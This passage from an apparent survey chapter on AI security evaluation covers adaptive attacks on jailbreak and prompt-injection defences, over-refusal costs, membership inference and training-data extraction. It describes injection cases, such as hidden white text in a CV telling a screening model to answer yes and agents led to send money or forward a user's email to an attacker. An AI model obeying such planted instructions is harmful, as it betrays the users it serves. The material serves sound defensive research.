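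The study shows that these twelve defences don't withstand strong attackers. It doesn't show what share of all defences would fail, because the team chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques, not at random. In the automated tests of detectors, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a commercial product may hide. However, more than 500 people in an open competition had less information and still got past the defences they faced.

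On one subset of cases, the human competitors as a group succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent of cases. Nasr and colleagues take this as evidence that human testing is still necessary. It is weaker evidence that people are better attackers, because a case counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of competitors succeeded.

#### Defences for agents

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result for eight defences that protect agents from prompt injection, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 test cases and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna 7B from 2023 and Llama 3 8B from 2024. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to use the attacker's chosen tool.

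Without a defence, ordinary injections succeeded 56 per cent of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9 per cent on the Llama agent. The best defence cut the rate on Vicuna to 12 per cent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against every defence on both agents. One detector caught 61 per cent of the ordinary injections on each agent, but only 1 per cent of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10 per cent on Llama. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, which is more than most real attackers have.

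Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against the Llama agent with a defence than ordinary attacks did against it without one. The adaptive attacks were much stronger, so this does not mean that the defences weakened the agent. To measure what a defence contributes, a tester has to run an equally strong attack on the undefended agent.

### Unlimited attackers and named budgets

An adaptive test without a budget may give two filters the same score, even if one would stop nearly all the attackers a company actually faces. Ehghaghi and colleagues raise this objection with the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other only on the tenth attempt, but a test that allows ten attempts scores both as failures.

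Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but they see a large difference between that and a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of processors.

Both positions fit the definition of *R*(*D*) if the claim includes a budget. Let 𝒯_b be the attacks that cost no more than *b*, in whatever unit the threat model uses. The worst case at that budget is

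$$R_b(D) = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_b} \alpha(\tau, D).$$

A developer can then make a claim that others can refute, such as an attack success rate of at most 5 per cent for a chat user with 1,000 queries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) works towards such comparisons by restricting every attacker to one message with no internal access and giving attacks of the same type equal query budgets.

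A test with a small budget can still be adaptive, because limiting how much work the attacker can do is no reason to assume that the attacker is ignorant of the defence. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, the attacker who considered the defence scored 0.85 on Gemma 3 with only four probes, compared with 0.53 for the attacker who did not.

The unit used for an attack budget also affects how hard a model appears to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation GCG needed to succeed on half of its goals against Qwen2.5 models from 2024. It took about 20 trillion operations on the version with half a billion parameters and 400 trillion on the version with 7 billion. The larger model looks 20 times as hard to break, but running it also takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from running the model on the attacker's computer, which an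 attacker who can send prompts to someone else's copy would not need to do.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev (2026) gives a mathematical argument that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. This seems to settle the question for unlimited attackers. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented the article as a reason to stop treating AI security as a one-time task.

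The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain strength leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a possible proof and accepts only if the proof is valid. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. The first version of the theorem assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The argument has four steps:

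1. The set of unacceptable prompts is infinite, because anyone can make such a prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a number *n*, and take the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. This program needs some fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the program is shorter than *n*.
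4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* would have output *x*, which contradicts the statement it had just found a proof of. So the checker never accepts a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the four steps do not prove this. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs that output a prompt. A filter instead has to decide whether the prompt is unacceptable, and the proof does not show that it must misjudge even one prompt.

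Some policies are easy to enforce perfectly. A short program can block every prompt that contains a listed word. Another can stop every jailbreak by blocking all prompts, but it fails Vassilev's definition of alignment because it also blocks acceptable ones. His conclusion is more plausible for policies about meaning and intent, but for those policies it rests on his informal argument that there are limitless ways to disguise a request in language.

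A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones exists in principle. Vassilev objects that the limits are so large that no organisation could go through every possible prompt in practice.

Even if every meaning-based policy can be bypassed, the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find a prompt that does so. If one prompt in *N* gets through and the attacker tries prompts at random, the search takes *N* attempts on average, and the theorem holds whether *N* is 20 or 10³⁰. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such a prompt. A claim that a defence resists attacks within a stated budget can therefore be correct even though a successful prompt exists.

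He therefore recommends that organisations search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding the next attack takes more resources than attackers have.

### What a defence costs the defender

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero against any adversary, but it is useless. Zhan and colleagues say that one cannot judge from their success rates which defence is better, because a good defence should also not disrupt normal use, and they did not measure that.

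A defence can make a system worse in three ways. It can make the system refuse harmless requests, and the share of these it refuses is called over-refusal. It can make the model worse at tasks it still attempts. It can also add delay and computation to every answer. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails, counts both the delay and the extra processor memory.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured over-refusal, task performance and the amount of extra text processed for 11 defences on six open models from 2024. One defence, Self-Defend, cut the share of unsafe questions that Gemma 2 9B answered from 11 per cent to zero. But it also made the model fully refuse more than half of the safe questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process.

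SmoothLLM, which queries the model several times per request, needed the most computation. A perplexity filter barely affected the model's accuracy on exam questions but refused many requests from ordinary users. PriorityGoal reduced the share of unsafe questions answered from 18 to 7.5 per cent on DeepSeek's model but raised it from 7.5 to 26 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues asked the unsafe questions without a jailbreak, so Self-Defend's score of zero is not evidence that it would stop an attacker.

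Refusing more often always lowers the success rate of a single attempt, even if the system refuses at random. Let β be the over-refusal rate. If a developer makes the system refuse a random share ρ of all requests, the two rates become

$$\alpha' = (1-\rho)\,\alpha, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \rho\,(1-\beta).$$

If α starts at 40 per cent and β at 2 per cent, refusing half of all requests at random lowers α to 20 per cent and raises β to 51 per cent. A defence that also lowers α to 20 per cent but refuses only 10 per cent of harmless requests is clearly better. A reader who saw only the α of 20 per cent could not tell the two apart.

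### FORTRESS and pairs of numbers

Scale AI designed its FORTRESS benchmark to address this problem. The public set has 500 adversarial prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a version of a famous 1950 robbery updated so that the thieves defeat modern security, and the harmless one asks for an account of the original event. A system that blocks every prompt about robberies will do well on the first and badly on the second.

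Each model gets two scores. The average risk score comes from the prompts' individual marking schemes, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for three judge models. The response's score is the percentage of questions to which most judges answer yes. As with StrongREJECT, an average of 25 need not mean that a quarter of the attacks worked. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. These are some results from Scale AI's leaderboard for models from 2024 and 2025, with an imaginary system added at the end:

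| System | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o1 | 19.4 | 5.1 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 61.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

Scale AI ranks models by risk score, so the imaginary system would come first, although the second column would show that it refuses harmless prompts. o1 clearly ranks above Claude 3.5 Haiku because it did better on both scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus are harder to rank. Sonnet gave less harmful help but refused 11 times as many harmless prompts, so the better choice depends on whether a company worries more about harmful help or needless refusals.

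FORTRESS uses single, fixed prompts, so its risk scores probably understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve. A strong defence on one product also does little against an attacker who can switch to another. Scale AI calculated the risk score for an attacker who could use all 26 models it tested and take the most harmful response to each prompt. The score was 89, compared with 78 for the worst single model.

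Developers have begun to report both numbers. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), the developer's system message raised the model's safety score on FORTRESS (100 minus the risk score) from 58.4 to 67.0. With that message, the model answered 96.4 per cent of the harmless prompts. The developer used one newer model as the judge, so these figures are not comparable with Scale AI's.

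An evaluation should state what population its harmless prompts represent, just as it should for harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found more over-refusal on XSTest than on ordinary users' questions, because XSTest questions are meant to be difficult. FORTRESS's harmless prompts also concern sensitive subjects, so an over-refusal score of 5 does not mean that the model refuses one in 20 everyday requests. But even a low over-refusal rate matters when most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a defence wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest, it refuses about 10,000 harmless requests in every million to stop at most 1,000 harmful ones.

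A low over-refusal score can be misleading, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research questions, therefore adds 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the time. Answering even one lowers the refusal rate to 93 per cent, so a model has to refuse all 15 to meet that threshold.

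### What a defence paper must report

A complete report states the claim, the strongest attempt to refute it, and the price of the defence. The results below are invented, for a filter that protects a chatbot against requests for help with fraud:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 5 per cent of fraud goals achieved by a chat user with 2,000 development queries and 20 attempts per goal |
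| Defence as tested | Dated versions of the filter and the model, with one threshold for every test in the paper |
| Attacker's knowledge | The filter's full design and code |
| Static result | 1 per cent, on a published set of jailbreaks |
| Adaptive result | 18 per cent, still rising when the queries ran out |
| Equally strong attack without the filter | 70 per cent |
| Who attacked | Two automated methods and ten outside experts, with the hours each spent |
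| Check on the verdicts | People read every claimed success and a sample of the failures |
| Harmless requests refused | 1 per cent of ordinary requests and 9 per cent of questions about fraud prevention; 0.5 and 3 per cent without the filter |
| Capability | Accuracy on a set of ordinary tasks, with and without the filter |
| Delay and computation | 0.3 seconds and 12 per cent more computation per answer |
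| Material for others | Code, all verdicts, and a version of the system that outsiders can attack |

The threshold has to stay the same throughout, because a developer could otherwise measure security with a strict filter and over-refusal with a lenient one. Nasr and colleagues particularly recommend the last item. They also advise developers to try to break their own defence by hand, since developers know best where it might be weak.

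In this example, the adaptive result refutes the claim of 5 per cent. The filter still cuts the attack's success rate from 70 to 18 per cent at the stated budget, so the company may want to deploy it with a more modest claim. If the developers had published only the static result, readers would have seen a success rate of 1 per cent and had no reason to doubt it.

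## Formal games for attacks on training data

When researchers control a model's training, they know exactly which items went into it, so they can define precisely what counts as a successful attack on the training data. They do this with formal games, a format borrowed from cryptography. Jailbreaks are harder to evaluate because someone has to judge whether the answer was harmful, and judges make mistakes.

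In a security game, a challenger runs the system and makes a secret random choice. An adversary with a stated form of access wins by guessing that choice correctly. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) surveys such games for machine learning. For membership inference alone, it finds versions that differ in small details, some of which substantially change the results.

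### The membership inference game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set out the game in five steps:

1. The challenger draws a training set *D* at random from a distribution 𝔻 and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin *b*. If *b* = 1, they pick an item at random from *D*. If *b* = 0, they draw a fresh item from 𝔻 that is not in *D*.
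3. The challenger hands the item to the adversary.
4. The adversary may query the model and draw more items from 𝔻, and then makes a guess *b̂*.
5. The adversary wins if *b̂* = *b*.

If the training set contains the records of patients with a particular infection, an adversary who wins reliably can find out who was infected.

Changing a step changes the threat model. This game measures the average risk because step 2 picks the item at random. If the adversary chose the item instead, the game would measure the worst-case risk, which may be that of a patient with very unusual records. Handing over the weights in step 4 gives the adversary white-box access.

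An adversary who ignores the model wins half the time. To measure what access to the model adds, researchers use the advantage, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack:

$$\text{Adv} = 2\Pr[\hat b = b] - 1.$$

With "member" as the positive verdict, the TPR is the share of members that the adversary flags, and the FPR is the share of non-members that they flag. Since the coin is fair, the chance of winning is ½ TPR + ½ (1 − FPR), and therefore

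$$\text{Adv} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

If the coin is not fair, the baseline has to change. When nine in ten items are members, an adversary who always answers "member" is right 90 per cent of the time without learning anything from the model.

### Equal advantage, unequal danger

Two attacks with the same advantage can pose very different risks. Suppose each attack below faces 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

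| | Indiscriminate attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.52 | 0.041 |
| FPR | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| Advantage | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Members flagged | 520 | 41 |
| Non-members flagged | 480 | 1 |
| Share of flagged items that are members | 52% | 98% |

When the indiscriminate attack flags an example as a member, it is right only slightly more than half the time. The selective attack identifies just 41 of the 1,000 members, but it does so with near certainty.

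Carlini and colleagues found this problem in a simple attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Models usually have a lower loss on items they were trained on, so the attack labels an item a member if its loss is low. It was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, only 48 per cent were members. Among the 1 per cent with the highest loss, none were. The attack could reliably identify only non-members, which is a much smaller threat to privacy.

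The AUROC, which papers on membership inference usually call the AUC, has the same weakness. It averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50 per cent, which are useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1 per cent, and the full curve of TPR against FPR. This is now a common standard, although many papers on language models use an FPR of 1 or 5 per cent.

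A low FPR is hard to measure on a small test set. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1 per cent is one false positive.

It also doesn't guarantee that a flag is trustworthy, because real attackers rarely face equal numbers of members and non-members. If only 1,000 of a million candidates are members, the selective attack flags 41 members and 999 non-members, so just 4 per cent of its flags are correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar effect for one of the strongest known attacks, whose precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower when the models did not overfit and the proportion of members was realistic.

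### Tests that a blind adversary can win

The game works only if members and non-members come from the same distribution. Non-members collected after training often break this rule, because they come from a later period or a different source. WikiMIA, a widely used test set from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. An adversary can score well on it by working out when a page was written.

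Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such sets with blind attacks, which see the item but never query the model. On all eight, a blind attack beat the best published result. These are five of them:

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
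| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The blind attacks were simple. On WikiMIA, checking whether a page mentions a date from 2023 or later gave a TPR of 52 per cent, better than the best attack that used a model. The 94.7 per cent came from a classifier based only on which words a page contains.

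Some teams had tried to remove the differences from their test sets. For Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, the team matched the original publication dates of members and non-members. But the library had added the non-members to its site later, after changing its web link format from ".htm" to ".html", and the blind attack detected such differences. For LAION-MI, the team machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, which removed unusual characters that remained in some members' captions. Even a one-month gap was detectable in the arXiv set. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a label used for submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

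The comparison is not entirely even, because most of the blind attacks learned from labelled members and non-members of the same test set, which many attacks on models do not use. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild some sets that were not public, and on three of the eight sets the blind attack won by less than a percentage point. Even so, a high score on these test sets is not evidence that a model leaked anything. The published attacks may still work, but these test sets cannot be used to find out. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) still uses WikiMIA as one of its three benchmarks.

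### Results from sounder tests

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored the same-distribution rule without training a new model. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, shuffled the training data and published its order, along with copies of the models saved partway through training. Wang and colleagues took the copy saved after 97,000 steps, near the end of the first pass through the data. They counted items that came before that step as members and items that came after it as non-members, so each item's group depended only on the shuffle.

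Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.505 on this split, as expected. Six published attacks on five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. One attack on the smallest model had a TPR of 2.5 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent. This is weak evidence that the attack works, because with 1,000 items of each kind, chance produces a result that high about once in 100 tests, and the study ran 30 tests.

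These six attacks are cheap to run, so their failure might reflect weak attacks rather than private models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this possibility with LiRA, an attack that Carlini and colleagues had introduced in 2021. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the item in their training data and some without, and then compares how well each group explains the target model's loss on that item:

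$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{loss} \mid \text{item in the training data})}{p(\text{loss} \mid \text{item not in the training data})}.$$

This corrects for how hard each example is to predict. A simple sentence has a low loss on almost any model, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on it.

Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 small language models on random subsets of a large web collection and used 128 reference models per attack. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Repeated passes made the attack more effective, raising the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth.

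Language models therefore leak membership, but only modestly when trained on each text once. The attacker must also train 128 similar models, which takes more computation than almost anyone attacking a large commercial model has. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve. This is plausible in practice but unproven, since any measured attack gives only a lower bound on the success of the best possible one.

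#### Matching instead of randomising

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) covered later stages of training by matching members to non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with open training data. Two attacks reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. Its AUC averaged 0.59 on data from the first stage of training and 0.78 on data from the middle stage, which included curated mathematics problems. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42.

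A blind classifier based on word counts scored 0.50 on the matched sets, so differences in vocabulary probably don't explain the results, though other differences might. Where the developers had selected data by quality, members came from just above the cut-off and non-members from just below it.

The team also removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data, but Wang and colleagues warn that this step can itself create a difference between members and non-members. Suppose a rare document has two copies. If both are in the training set, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both are in the held-out set, a filter that only compares held-out texts with training texts leaves two. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids this, but outsiders cannot do that once a model exists. *Hubble* (2025) avoids the problem by training new models on data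 with randomly chosen passages inserted, varying the number of copies.

#### One item or a whole collection

A signal too weak to show whether a model trained on one text can still show whether it trained on a large collection. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Maini and colleagues that combines the evidence from many items. Applied to a publisher's 10,000 articles, the indiscriminate attack from the earlier table would flag about 5,200 if the model had trained on all of them and about 4,800 if it had trained on none. If the errors are independent, either count would typically vary by only about 50 by chance, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. But the publisher has to know that the rate for non-members is 48 per cent, which again requires comparable articles that the model was not trained on.

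### Extracting the text itself

Researchers most often measure extraction with a test called "discoverable extraction". They give the model the first part of a training text, often 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Usually the model picks the most probable token at every step, so each text needs only one attempt.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that testing a model with greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token, can miss texts the model has memorised. In one example, Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a continuation correctly, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged and never returned to the original text. With ordinary random sampling, the same model produced all 50 tokens 16 per cent of the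 time, so a user could expect to see the text about once in every six attempts.

They therefore define a text as (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent samples produce it at least once with probability at least *p*. Let *p_z* be the chance that one sample produces the exact continuation. By the same reasoning as for best-of-*K* rates, the condition is

$$1 - (1-p_z)^n \ge p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

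If *p_z* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.9, the right-hand side is log 0.1 / log 0.99, or about 229.1, so the adversary needs 230 samples. They need 69 for a 50 per cent chance and 459 for a 99 per cent chance.

The tester can calculate *p_z* without drawing samples by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. For example, a model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of about 91 per cent has a *p_z* of about 0.01. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation against 1,000 samples for each of 250 texts, and the results agreed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that don't generate text from left to right.

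The definition leaves *n* and *p* open, and Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values. A company might tolerate a stock phrase that appears within ten samples but not a phone number that appears within 10,000, especially because an attacker can check a phone number by calling it. One option is to set *n* above the number of queries an attacker could afford or the service would allow.

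It also has no equivalent of the non-members in the membership game. A model may continue a text correctly because the text is predictable, as with a list of the months. Planting random secrets in the training data provides a baseline. If a developer inserts a random four-digit PIN, an adversary who has never seen the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, so consistently doing better is evidence of a leak.

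Membership inference can succeed on a model even when extraction is impractical. In 2025 experiments by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in a model's training data were in it. Yet a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of these texts would have required about 230,000 samples. A company that tested only for extraction would have found no leak, but membership results alone would have revealed little about whether its customers could read the training data.

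### What the game settles and what it leaves open

Writing the attack as a game forces a paper to state who picks the item, what the adversary can see and what blind guessing would achieve. It also makes proofs possible, which jailbreak research mostly lacks. The best-known guarantee is differential privacy, under which replacing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Salem and colleagues show how a bound on advantage under this guarantee carries over to membership inference:

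$$\text{Adv} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

With δ close to zero, the limit is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1, but more than 0.999 for ε = 8. The limit holds for every adversary, including those that have the model's weights and unlimited computation.

A proof about one game does not always carry over to another. Low advantage in the membership game does not rule out reconstructing a record, because the usual reconstruction game gives the adversary every other record in the training set. Salem and colleagues conclude that no single game suits every purpose.

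The rule in step 2 that a non-member must not be in *D* lets an adversary identify some members without querying the model. Some texts, such as standard software licences, are so common that almost every large training set contains them, so an adversary who sees one can answer "member". If the challenger instead draws non-members from the whole distribution, this no longer works, but some "non-members" will be in the training data.

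The most important choice is what counts as one item. In *CheckMIABench*, an item is a fixed-length block that the developers packed from web documents, so it may not correspond to a single document. In other games, an item is all the records of one person. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), the attacker tries to determine whether an entity appeared anywhere in the training data.

Partial copies raise a similar problem. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues accept a text as a non-member only if less than 20 per cent of its 13-token sequences appear in the training data. MIMIR, an earlier test set, used a threshold of 80 per cent. A news article with half of its sequences in the training data, perhaps because other sites quoted it, can therefore be a non-member in MIMIR but not in *OLMo-Detect*.

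The choice also determines what a privacy guarantee protects. Suppose a woman's phone number appears on 50 web pages, and a developer trains with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, counting each page as one record. An adversary trying to tell whether any single page was in the data has an advantage of at most 0.05. But replacing all 50 pages can change the probability of an outcome by up to a factor of *e*^(50 × 0.1), or *e*⁵. The limit on the advantage therefore rises to 0.99 for an adversary trying to tell whether her number was in the data.

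## Prompt injection, altered weights and watermark removal

The fraud study's specification describes a user who types messages into a company's chatbot. Several of its entries change if the adversary is a third party, has a copy of the model, or works only on finished output.

| Field | Prompt injection | Altered weights | Watermark removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Someone who writes part of the content a model processes | Someone with a copy of the weights | Someone with a marked text or picture |
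| Possible changes | That content only | Every weight | The finished output only |
| Success | The system does something the user did not ask for | The altered model gives harmful help and still works well enough to be useful | The detector misses the mark and the output keeps its quality |
| Check | Often a program that inspects mail, files or accounts | A judge, plus a test of ability | The detector at a fixed threshold, plus a measure of quality |
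| Budget | Injected texts tried, queries to the system | Training steps, examples, settings tried, computation | Edits, quality checks, queries to the detector |
| Baseline | The same system with no injection | The same training on an undefended model | The marked output, unedited |

### Prompt injection as a second task

In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) define the attack through two tasks. Suppose an employer uses a language model to check whether job applicants have three years' experience with a programming tool. The employer's question is the target instruction *s*ᵗ, and an applicant's CV is the target data *x*ᵗ. The employer's software joins the two into one text, written *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ, and sends it to the model *f*, which returns *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ).

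A dishonest applicant adds white text on a white background, telling the model to answer yes. This is an injected task, with its own instruction *s*ᵉ and data *x*ᵉ. The attack 𝒜 combines it with the CV to make compromised data,

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e),$$

and the model now returns *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*). Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a prompt injection modifies the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

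In this threat model, the attacker can put any text into the data but cannot change the employer's question or the model. The attacker knows that the application uses a language model but not which one or what its instructions are.

The words "instead of" fit an agent less well than they fit the CV example, where the model gives only one answer. An agent might summarise a user's email as requested and also forward it to a stranger. A victim who gets a good summary has less reason to look for the theft. An evaluation of agents therefore has to score the user's task and the attacker's task separately.

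### AgentDojo's three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for prompt injection that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with working tools and invented data. A user task might be to pay a bill, and an injection task to send money to the attacker. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an incoming email.

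A program compares the state of the environment before and after each run to check whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs, each combining a user task with an injection task, in which the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects.
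- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

By these definitions, a run in which the agent does both tasks is a success for the attacker and a failure for the user. In the remaining runs neither succeeds, for example because the agent stopped working.

Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report one minus utility under attack as the "untargeted" attack success rate. This can mislead because it counts tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. An agent that solves 66 per cent of tasks when it is not under attack would have an untargeted rate of about 34 per cent even if the attacker did nothing.

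The two utility measures also weight the environments differently. The original version pairs every user task with every injection task in its environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Share of user tasks | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 41% | 38% |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 22% | 17% |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 21% | 22% |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 16% | 23% |
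| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that always solves the banking tasks and half of the others, and that no attack affects, would have a benign utility of 58 per cent and a utility under attack of 61 per cent. The attacks would appear to help it because banking tasks count for more in the second figure. A tester can avoid this by comparing the two on the same pairs, counting each unattacked result as often as its task appears in them.

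#### Failing at the attacker's task

In the 2024 tests, the best models solved less than 66 per cent of user tasks even when there was no attack. Prompt injection attacks succeeded in less than 25 per cent of cases against the best agents, and in 8 per cent when a separate detector screened the data. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed to complete them.

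A low success rate can therefore reflect an agent's incompetence rather than its resistance to injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a baseline in AgentDojo that helps to separate the two, in which the tester gives each injection task to the agent as an ordinary user request. If an agent completes 40 per cent of the tasks this way, a targeted success rate of 30 per cent is three quarters of what the agent can do. If it completes 90 per cent, the same rate is only a third. By 2026 AgentDojo had over 900 pairs, so a paper also needs to state which version it used.

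#### Defences that stop the work

*PIArena* (2026) divides defences into prevention, which is meant to let the model finish the user's task even though the data contains an injection, and detection, which is meant only to spot the injection. A detector measured by targeted success rate gets full credit for blocking an email that the user needed.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an extreme case from tests on AgentDojo. Under one attack on an agent built on Qwen3 4B, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, a new training method. But PromptGuard discards any document it flags, and the agent it protected finished only 16 per cent of the users' tasks.

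When not under attack, the PIPETTE agent completed 65 per cent of tasks, up from 62 per cent before the training. Ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 especially vulnerable tasks. The tasks differed as well as the attackers' effort, so the higher rate does not measure the effect of rewriting alone.

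*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that existing defences did worse than their developers had reported when tested against adaptive attacks and on a wide range of tasks.

Third-party instructions can be harmless. A repair shop may email a customer steps for returning a laptop, and an assistant that ignores every instruction in an email cannot help with the return. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions like these along with longer tasks. A defence could score well on a test without them by ignoring every third-party instruction.

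#### Thousands of successes, few distinct attacks

Automated attackers may also produce thousands of working injections that are mostly variations on one trick. In an experiment that Help Net Security describes, the attack program PISmith broke 69 per cent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while another program, RL-Hammer, broke 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the target model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. The strongest attack hijacked 19 tasks on the model retrained with PISmith's larger collection and 11 on the model retrained with RL-Hammer's.

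With 40 tasks, that gap alone could be luck, although the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers partly blame repetition. Both programs checked for variety by measuring differences in wording, and an attacker can pass that check by changing capital letters. A developer who claims to have hardened an agent against thousands of attacks should therefore state how many techniques those attacks use.

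### A guarantee from information flow

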